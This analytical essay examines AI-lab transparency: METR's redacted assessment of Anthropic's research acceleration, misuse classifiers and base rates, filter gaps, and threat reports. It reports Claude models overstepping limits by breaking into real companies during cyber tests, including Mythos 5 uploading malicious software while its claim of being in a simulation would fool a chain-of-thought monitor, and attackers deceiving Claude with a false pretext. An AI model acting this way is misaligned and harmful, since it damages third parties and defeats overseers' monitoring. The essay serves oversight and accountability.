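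METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships had affected the result. It offered companies a "silent exit option", which let them leave the project without publicity, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

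METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible. For example, an evaluator shouldn't publish criticism it can't defend. But the choices also removed information before any company had to ask for a redaction. If companies can leave quietly, the ones that stay may be those with the least to hide, and readers can't tell from the published report whether a company dropped out. Readers also can't take the lack of a complaint about a redaction to mean that METR agreed with it.

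### The November assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It has the largest gap so far between what an evaluator saw and what it could show. The speed-up matters because a lab whose models help build better models could develop dangerous capabilities faster than it can make them safe. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

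METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, under different terms from its embedded team. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Anthropic supplied data that outsiders almost never see, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length. The data included:

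- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- figures on training compute and on how efficiently Anthropic uses it;
- records of which staff had contributed to which advances;
- internal surveys, and counts of the code that staff had produced;
- documents about research that AI had done on its own.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. It then sent Anthropic a full report of roughly 100 pages.

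METR's main conclusion is that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the visible evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

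METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff mostly use the models as assistants, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months.

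Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public version also omits the detailed description of the data METR received. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

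METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on hidden material. These terms appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening on a site that reposts other outlets' work. According to the translation, the assessment includes a table of the key evidence METR could and could not discuss, and METR says it has accounted for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But METR could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing the secret information.

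The redactions are particularly costly here because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. "The public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal," METR wrote in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

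### How much of the finding can outsiders test?

The visible evidence supports METR's conclusions to very different degrees.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled | Index scores, including those of three recent unreleased models | The hidden evidence that made METR take the figure more seriously |
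| AI causes most of the speed-up | Its timing, some interview comments, and staff surveys | Most of the reasoning behind the figure of 80% |
| No major bottleneck is likely within 12 months | METR's warning that its view changed several times as it learned more | The analysis of the bottlenecks |

The doubling has had the most scrutiny. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that one model in the series, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the last year, 5 of them from the jump, the other 14 would mean steady progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before, which is the figure Ord arrives at.

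Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. This may well be true, and METR does say that the redacted evidence strengthened its belief in the doubling. But then critics can challenge only the weaker part of the argument. If Ord is right about the scores, readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence is enough to support the conclusion.

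Outsiders can do some checks. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, analysed public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. However, the speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with rivals' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests.

Public models also give less clear evidence about the pace of progress than internal ones. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise not sped up. The system card for an earlier Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

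The cause of the speed-up is harder to check. One researcher told METR that Anthropic was finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In informal polls on Slack, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because faster individuals don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. A reader who knew only about the polls and interviews would have little reason to choose 80% over, say, 50%.

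METR's change of mind is also some evidence. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so confirmation bias is a less likely explanation for its conclusion. But Anthropic's data, or the way its staff explained them, could still have been misleading.

The statement about bottlenecks needs the most caution because it is a forecast, METR is not confident in it, and Anthropic removed the supporting analysis. A reader can reasonably conclude that an informed outsider looked for an obvious obstacle and didn't find one, which is much weaker than knowing that none exists.

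One remedy would be to let a second group read the full report in confidence and say whether they would have drawn the same conclusions. This would avoid giving rivals the roadmap that worries McCandlish. Thezvi supports a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic for the report.

### Comparing the public and private versions

METR published a second document on 5 November, a review of what Anthropic had said about automated research in its August 2026 risk report. METR had read the public report, a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

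Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its research progress. By then, it plans to have stronger security against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. The public report said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

The public wording was literally true, but it would have been just as true if the estimate had been 1.1 instead of 1.97. A reader could not have known that Anthropic was almost at the threshold of 2, and such estimates are uncertain enough that 1.97 is hardly distinguishable from 2. However, Anthropic had also said that it was less confident than before that it remained below a doubling. Benzinga (2026) reported that this was because Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no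 longer captured improvements in the models. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

The August report also contained a good deal that Anthropic could have withheld. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls some of the new information alarming and takes its inclusion as a moderately good sign, provided that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it". That condition is the difficult part, because a lab can earn trust by admitting several embarrassing facts and still leave out another.

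Anthropic tried to address this by having one of its own models review the draft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic included it in the report.

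In one respect this is a stronger check than most outsiders can make, because the model could search for facts that the draft didn't mention. Someone who reads the draft with and without redactions sees only what the company wrote down. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its sources and wrote its instructions, and the review opens with an acknowledgment of the conflict of interest. The Hugging Face investigators had also found that an AI model can describe the misconduct of other agents too gently. A review like this can prompt a company to put something back, but it gives outsiders little independent reason to believe that nothing is missing.

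### What to check in a report

Readers who can't see the evidence can still learn a lot from the description of how the evaluator worked. The scope is the first thing to check, because it determines which questions the report could have answered. METR's interviews at Anthropic, for example, followed a predefined scope that left out particularly sensitive topics. Readers can also easily credit an evaluator with reviewing more than it did. METR (2026) lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's 186-page August report, on automated research and on misalignment in high-stakes settings, so it would be wrong to cite METR as having approved the whole document.

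A good account of access includes what the evaluator asked for and did not get. METR disclosed that Anthropic had denied a small number of its requests for data. It also helps readers to know which conclusions those data would have affected, since one refused request may matter more than many granted ones.

It also matters who chose the data. METR called its pipeline of information at Anthropic "relatively narrow". The two employees it worked with most closely collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believed they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration, so relying on them was reasonable. But if they had misunderstood something, METR might well have repeated the mistake. The best protection is a check for missing data that doesn't depend on the lab's selection, like the random sample of messages that exposed the missing transcripts in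 the Hugging Face case.

An evaluation report should say who could redact it and on what grounds. A right to remove any non-public information, which Anthropic had in November, covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a lab. A short list of categories that can be redacted is better, because readers can then judge whether a missing fact plausibly belongs to one of them.

Finally, readers can check whether and how the evaluator was allowed to object to redactions. In the November assessment, METR could say that its findings depended on hidden evidence. Reuters reported that METR's embedded team at Anthropic has the stronger right to question a particular redaction in public. Silence from evaluators who have that right is mildly reassuring, but if evaluators lack it, readers can't infer from their silence whether they agreed with the redactions.

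## Why do labs miss some harmful users?

Even a lab that was fully open about misuse could report only the cases it had found. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and its staff can read only a tiny fraction of what they write, so classifiers do most of the searching. A harmful user can go undetected because no classifier was built for that kind of harm, because the lab tuned the classifier to ignore weak signals, or because someone switched it off.

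### The long tail

People use chatbots mostly for a few common purposes, such as writing, coding and looking things up. The remaining uses, known as the long tail, are many and varied, and each is too rare to have its own rule or filter. One person might want help forging a vet's certificate before selling a lame horse. Another might want to work out which evenings an elderly neighbour's carer is away. Both requests could lead to real harm, but a lab is unlikely to have a classifier for either.

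Labs concentrate on harms they can name in advance, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and images of child abuse, because these are among the most serious and because a classifier needs examples to learn from. Even within one of these categories, some cases are much easier to find than others. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports that the company sent to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation cases, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from software that matched a file to a known abuse image by its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child.

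Those numbers reflect what Anthropic detected, which may differ a lot from how often each thing happened. Software is probably better at matching a fingerprint, which takes no judgement, than at recognising grooming, which requires understanding a conversation.

A lab can cover more of the rare kinds of misuse by asking a general AI model whether a conversation breaks any of the lab's rules. But such a broad question can produce more false alarms, which quickly become a problem when there are so many conversations to check.

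### Why most alarms are false

The base rate is the share of all users who are harmful. Suppose that 12,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are harmful, or one in 100,000, and that a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The total number of users comes from OpenAI, and the other figures are invented.

The filter would flag 11,880 dangerous people and miss 120. It would also flag about 1.2 million harmless people (0.1% of 1.2 billion), so only about 1% of the people it flagged would be dangerous.

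In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of dangerous users the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless users it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When harm is this rare, the false-alarm rate *f* matters far more than the catch rate *c*. Raising *c* from 99% to 100% would hardly change the share of flags that are right. For half of them to be right, *f* has to fall to about *b*, which is 0.001% here.

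| | 0.1% of harmless users flagged | 0.001% of harmless users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users flagged | 11,880 | 11,880 |
| Dangerous users missed | 120 | 120 |
| Harmless users flagged | About 1.2 million | About 12,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 1% | About 50% |
| Reviewers needed | About 5,000 | About 100 |

The last row assumes that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, works 40 hours a week, and has to clear each week's flags before the next week's arrive. Flags on users with long histories may take longer than ten minutes.

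If the lab banned everyone the less precise filter flagged, it would ban about 100 harmless people for each dangerous one. Human review prevents this only if the reviewers are very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, the lab would still ban about 12,000 harmless people, slightly more than the number of dangerous people the filter had caught. These mistakes would probably fall more often on people like virologists and security researchers, who might set off the filter every week, while most people never would.

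A lab often reduces false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before it flags anyone, which lets more of the dangerous users through. The table leaves this out, since it keeps the number of missed users the same when the filter improves. Anthropic has seen this effect while monitoring its own staff's use of AI for misbehaving agents. A second filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true hits, according to thezvi. About 50 runs a week reach a human reader.

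Suppose a second filter similarly cut the 1.2 million false alarms to about 6,500, but also lost half of the dangerous users the first had flagged. Reviewers could manage the remaining cases, which would include 5,940 dangerous people, but the lab would now miss more than 6,000 dangerous people instead of 120.

A lab would also struggle to find out how many harmful users it was missing. It could check a random sample of the users its filter had passed, but in the original example only about one in 10 million of those users is dangerous. Labs therefore test their filters on staged attacks, and the results depend on how closely those attacks resemble what real users do.

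### What a conversation doesn't reveal

The same request can be legitimate or harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning a poisoning could ask some of the same questions, and has every reason to sound like a scientist.

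Conversations often don't contain the facts that would show whether a user intends harm. Someone who asks how to get into a locked phone may have forgotten the code or taken the phone from a partner. A more capable classifier can detect subtler hints, but it can't determine whose phone it is.

Labs can also miss harm that builds up over many sessions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, describes the company's concern that cyberattacks and work on biological weapons may involve no single request that looks harmful. The pattern appears only when someone looks at the requests together. If several people work towards the same goal from different accounts, the lab first has to realise that the accounts are connected.

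Looking at requests together can also protect customers. Anthropic described criminals who took over a customer's account or API key and used it to attack that customer. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time.

That kind of comparison requires records. Some business customers have zero-retention terms, under which the lab doesn't keep their conversations. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't look back a week later at what came before it.

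### From a flag to a ban

Labs can handle different flags in different ways. On its Responsible Scaling Policy page, Anthropic (2026) still publishes an October 2024 plan for combining its checks. Classifiers would read each question and answer in real time and could stop the model while it was writing. Other classifiers would examine the conversation afterwards, when a slower analysis that used more computing power would not keep the user waiting. A small model could scan everything using little computing power and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. Human reviewers would handle cases that needed judgement. By May 2025, Anthropic's safeguards plan listed both real-time classifiers and later "offline" monitoring, along with access controls, threat intelligence and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

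A false alarm harms the user much less at the start of this process than at the end. When the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 fires, for example, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it considered the possible harm catastrophic. It would be wrong to accept that many false alarms when deciding whom to ban.

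Users can object to a minor error only if they know about it. In June 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had promised to tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns.

If Anthropic concludes that someone has broken its rules, it may warn them, suspend them or close their account. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Banned users can appeal, and 398,000 did. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

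Anthropic mistakenly banned roughly 42,000 accounts or more, assuming that it overturned bans because they were wrong. The upper end is much less certain because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. About one in nine or ten of those appeals succeeded. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, Anthropic would have mistakenly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That is probably too high, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, though some of them will have given up or opened another account instead.

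Appeals against Anthropic's bans have become more likely to succeed. In the second half of 2025 Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed, according to the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That share has since risen to nearly 11%, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people, or that it became more willing to correct them.

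The ban total includes people who broke the commercial terms or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't give a separate number for each reason, so the nearly eightfold rise in bans doesn't show that dangerous use rose. Older figures may also count different things. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude.

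Anthropic also reports child abuse material to NCMEC and responds to legal requests from police and governments. Deciding whether to contact the police about a user who may be planning violence is harder, as OpenAI found in the Tumbler Ridge case. A false alarm could send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company said it had blocked all the malicious activity it identified and shared information with governments and other companies (Associated Press, 2026). Even if true, this does not cover malicious activity that Anthropic did not identify.

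### What published error rates measure

In January 2026 Anthropic said that its classifiers had cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded in tests from 86% to 4.4%, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). The classifiers also raised costs and made Claude refuse more harmless requests.

This is a large improvement, but 4.4% is a share of attempts to get past safeguards, not the share of harmful users whom Anthropic misses, and one person can make many attempts. The figure also leaves out everyone who had no need to get past a safeguard because none covered what they wanted. And the result depends on the attackers. thezvi notes that UK AISI appears to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, which suggests that a lab could get a misleadingly good score by testing only against attacks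 it had thought of itself.

The change to Fable 5's biology filter is the best recent evidence on false alarms. In August 2026, after consulting internal and external experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train the classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests and the kinds of professional research that could be used for good or harm. If so, most of the requests the original filter diverted were ones Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer.

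Some of the remaining 15% are harmless. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet rely on it. Anthropic plans to give them access through separate programmes that check who they are, which would provide some of the information about intent missing from a conversation. It did not publish the share of harmless requests that the filter still catches or the share of harmful ones that it misses, so outsiders can't do the base-rate calculation for the real filter.

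Anthropic has also tested its safeguards on the incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies during cybersecurity tests. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Separate classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of them. A new monitor that reads the model's chain of thought afterwards would have missed the worst case, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, the monitor would have classified its actions as harmless.

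Three cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a filter can fail by treating false claims in the text it checks as true. People can also lie about their intentions, so monitoring for misuse could have the same weakness.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for those break-ins is the largest published example of looking for a few harmful events in a huge set of records. The records came from its own testing and training, not from customer conversations.

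Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents for the search, partly so that it could disclose any incidents quickly, and reported three incidents on 30 July. Thezvi points out that Anthropic had not noticed any of them until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office asked which period, models and types of test the search had covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents.

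Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts it came across in August while gathering material for METR. The first search had left out these transcripts, in which the model also turned out to have internet access. The incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed it because the filter was never run on that transcript.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records from reinforcement learning. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

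The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 2.3 million for each of the four incidents found. This ratio isn't a fair measure of the filter's accuracy, since the first stage was looking for internet access, most of which is harmless. A human team could not have read all 9.2 million transcripts, so the conclusion that there was no fifth incident depends heavily on Claude's judgement.

Finding all four again is encouraging, although Anthropic already knew what they looked like. It also had advantages it would lack when investigating customers. It owned the records, could keep them as long as it liked, and knew what the models were supposed to be doing in each test. Investigators looking for misuse would have to cope with missing data, unknown intentions and people trying not to be found.

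### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people, mostly contractors, had access. The Next Web reports that most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and that the whole group generated around 133 million exchanges.

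The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording which exchanges the classifiers would have flagged, so there were no warnings for anyone to find. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many vendors' checks were not good enough to stop people who might seek such weapons.

Once it knew about the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the users had written. The results narrowed quickly:

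- The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
- Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms.
- Of the other 440, all but 62 came from people whom Anthropic had asked to attack its safeguards.
- Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attacks chosen at random.

They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes an attacker would need help over a long period.

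thezvi agrees that long contact is more dangerous but doubts that short contact is safe. Someone who already had most of what they needed might be stuck on one problem, and a single answer could be enough. This is a fair objection to the reasoning. It doesn't change what the staff found when they read the transcripts, but they read only those that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and the published accounts give no miss rate for that search.

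The gap may be more worrying than anything in the transcripts. Even a filter that scored perfectly in testing would have caught nobody on these platforms. Anthropic concluded that similar unknown gaps were now more likely to exist, and it retroactively raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

The same platforms also had a problem with unauthorized access. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained an API key and used models without permission. These included the powerful Mythos Preview, which they could access without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned about the access from an outside tip and closed it off within 90 minutes.

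### The privacy objection

Labs could catch more harmful users by keeping more data and searching it more thoroughly. Anthropic, for example, plans to keep conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. According to the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is in effect telling customers who want none of their data kept that it intends to override that preference to improve detection. The blogger expects that some heavily regulated businesses may leave.

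Customers have understandable reasons to object to Anthropic storing their conversations. A hospital or a law firm may have promised its own clients that nobody else will keep their information. Even if Anthropic doesn't want to look at the stored conversations, thieves can steal them and governments can demand them.

Monitoring also mostly exposes people who have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, reviewers would read the private conversations of about 1.2 million harmless people each week to find fewer than 12,000 dangerous ones. Some of those conversations would be about illness, debt or a failing marriage. People may stop asking for help with such things if they know a stranger might read what they write.

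Anthropic replies that some serious attacks can't be seen by looking at one request at a time, and that customers are among the victims. ai.rud.is considers the second argument stronger and compares it to ordinary security logging. A company that has lost control of its account would probably want someone to notice. The first argument is also strong for biological weapons, where missing one person could lead to a great many deaths. It is much weaker for minor rule violations, so a lab that keeps data to catch the worst attacks should not feel free to search it for everything else.

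Outside researchers can do some analysis without seeing individual conversations. In one project, Anthropic let them study how people use Claude, but kept the conversations on its own servers and shared only combined results that protected users' privacy. This could help a lab discover rare kinds of misuse it hadn't thought of, such as a new type of fraud, but it wouldn't identify the people committing the fraud.

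Keeping data for thirty days is also a compromise, because it would reveal an attack that takes two weeks but only part of one that takes six months. Reducing false alarms might do more for privacy than shortening that period. In the example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would spare nearly 1.2 million harmless people a week from having their conversations read, even if the lab kept the data just as long. Anthropic's enforcement figures don't include its real false-alarm rate, so customers weighing up the new policy can't estimate how often its staff would read harmless messages.

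## Who investigates misuse, and who can check the findings?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, too many to have examined each one closely. Labs give cases that look organised or unusually dangerous to a threat intelligence team for closer investigation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have such a team and publish some of their cases. Outsiders can read these reports but can almost never see the conversations behind them.

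### From a lead to a public report

Anthropic's public *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in the team's work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The first lead may come from a lab's own filters and enforcement staff, partner organisations or public sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), for instance, describes a case that began with a lead from WhatsApp. A network based in Cambodia had been using ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams, and for impersonating the police.

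Investigators then look for other accounts in the same operation. They might compare payment details and network addresses, or look for nearly identical prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert community in Israel, a website of copied academic work, and a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia.

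Linking accounts is much harder when attackers use someone else's. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reports that one hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. The attacker's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners. Banning such an account also cuts off a customer who has done nothing wrong.

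Staff also have to look beyond the conversations to work out what the user was doing. In October, OpenAI investigated a Russian operation that ran a fake research organisation in Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports about their successes, and to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims, and an investigator who had only the chats might have greatly overestimated what the operation achieved.

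How precisely investigators can identify who is responsible for misuse varies a lot. Anthropic traced one espionage group to Changsha in China and identified two of its members as computing undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job at a security company. In the Latin American case, OpenAI traced the accounts to Russia but did not name who was ultimately behind them. Anthropic warns that investigators can no longer infer much from an attacker's skill, because AI lets one person run a campaign that used to need a team.

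The lab then bans the accounts. An early ban limits the damage, but it also alerts the attackers, perhaps before investigators have found the rest of the group. Banned users may come back, as a probably Russian influence operation did in a case OpenAI reported in October 2025. They can also move to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, so no lab can be sure of seeing a whole operation.

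If the attackers have broken into other organisations, those victims need to know. After banning accounts linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, Anthropic contacted victims, governments and other companies. Labs can also share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a network address or a file signature, that others can use to recognise the same attacker. A hospital, for example, can search its own records for such an address without seeing any chats.

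Finally, the team uses what it learned to improve the lab's filters, and sometimes publishes the case. By then the lab has found the evidence, interpreted it and decided which parts to make public.

### What the threat reports leave out

Anthropic's September report covers seven areas, from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic says that it chose the "most notable and novel" activity and that the cases are not typical misuse. That is a sensible way to warn other companies about new methods, but readers can't learn from it how common those methods are. Anthropic also doesn't say in the introduction how many operations it found in total. One of the seven areas is distillation (copying a model through mass queries), which mainly threatens Anthropic's own business.

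A separate Anthropic study examines 832 accounts that the company banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and summarises what each was doing. A set this large is less likely to consist only of dramatic cases. But it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the study can't show whether the people the company failed to catch behave differently.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a running total of more than 40 networks "disrupted and reported" since February 2024. This excludes any networks OpenAI disrupted without reporting or never found. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two operations, a Russian one and one from Iran. CNA reports that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved.

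The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real media outlets under seven invented bylines. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the operation may have used ChatGPT for over a year. Readers could judge OpenAI's detection much better if the company routinely gave the dates of the first known misuse and of its discovery. But they can check parts of this case themselves, because the articles were public and one fake journalist's social media accounts were visibly based in Iran.

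OpenAI also chooses which subjects to publicise. In June 2026 it released *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, about two groups of accounts that probably came from China. The operations may well have been real and worth exposing, but OpenAI has a large stake in those debates and may benefit if people associate one side with a foreign government.

Google has an advantage here because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins for the victims. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's cases, activity on Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. So Google can sometimes find misuse from traces attackers leave elsewhere. In one case, Mandiant found that an attacker inside a victim's cloud systems had used an AI coding chatbot to plan and run the theft of thousands of passwords and keys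 in under six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Google also found an exposed server that held the instructions for the attacker's AI agents.

Some of Google's evidence concerns other labs' products. One Chinese espionage group used software that let it switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. This makes Google a partial check on its rivals, but it also means its reports don't measure how often people misuse Gemini. Google also sells security services, and according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, the company recommends Gemini as part of the defence against the attacks it describes.

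A lab could use outside tips to estimate how many operations it missed, which it cannot count directly. Suppose its filters find 60 operations in a year, and other companies independently report 20, of which the filters had already found 12, or 60%. If the filters also caught 60% of all operations, there were about 100 in total. The true total would be higher if the filters and the other companies tend to notice the same careless criminals. A lab could publish the three counts (60, 20 and 12 in this example) without revealing anything about a customer.

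### The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

The best-known threat report from an AI lab is also one of the hardest to check. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

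According to Anthropic, people chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks for Claude. Claude scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Each task could look like ordinary technical work on its own. The operators also told Claude it was working for a security company on a legitimate test.

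Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. During a ten-day investigation, it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

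The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second during the attack. It now wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the error openly, but the two versions describe very different attacks, and only someone with Anthropic's logs could have established which was right.

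Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, suggested that Anthropic had left them out to avoid being challenged, and thought existing defences would probably catch the common tools the attackers had used. Others doubted that the AI had acted as autonomously as the report claimed. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could.

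Anthropic's figure of 80–90% is hard to interpret even if the count is correct. A program that tries a thousand passwords performs nearly all of the actions in a break-in, but the person who chose the target and knew where to find the passwords may have done most of the difficult work. Others can't compare the figure with ordinary automated hacking unless Anthropic explains what it counted as a unit of work.

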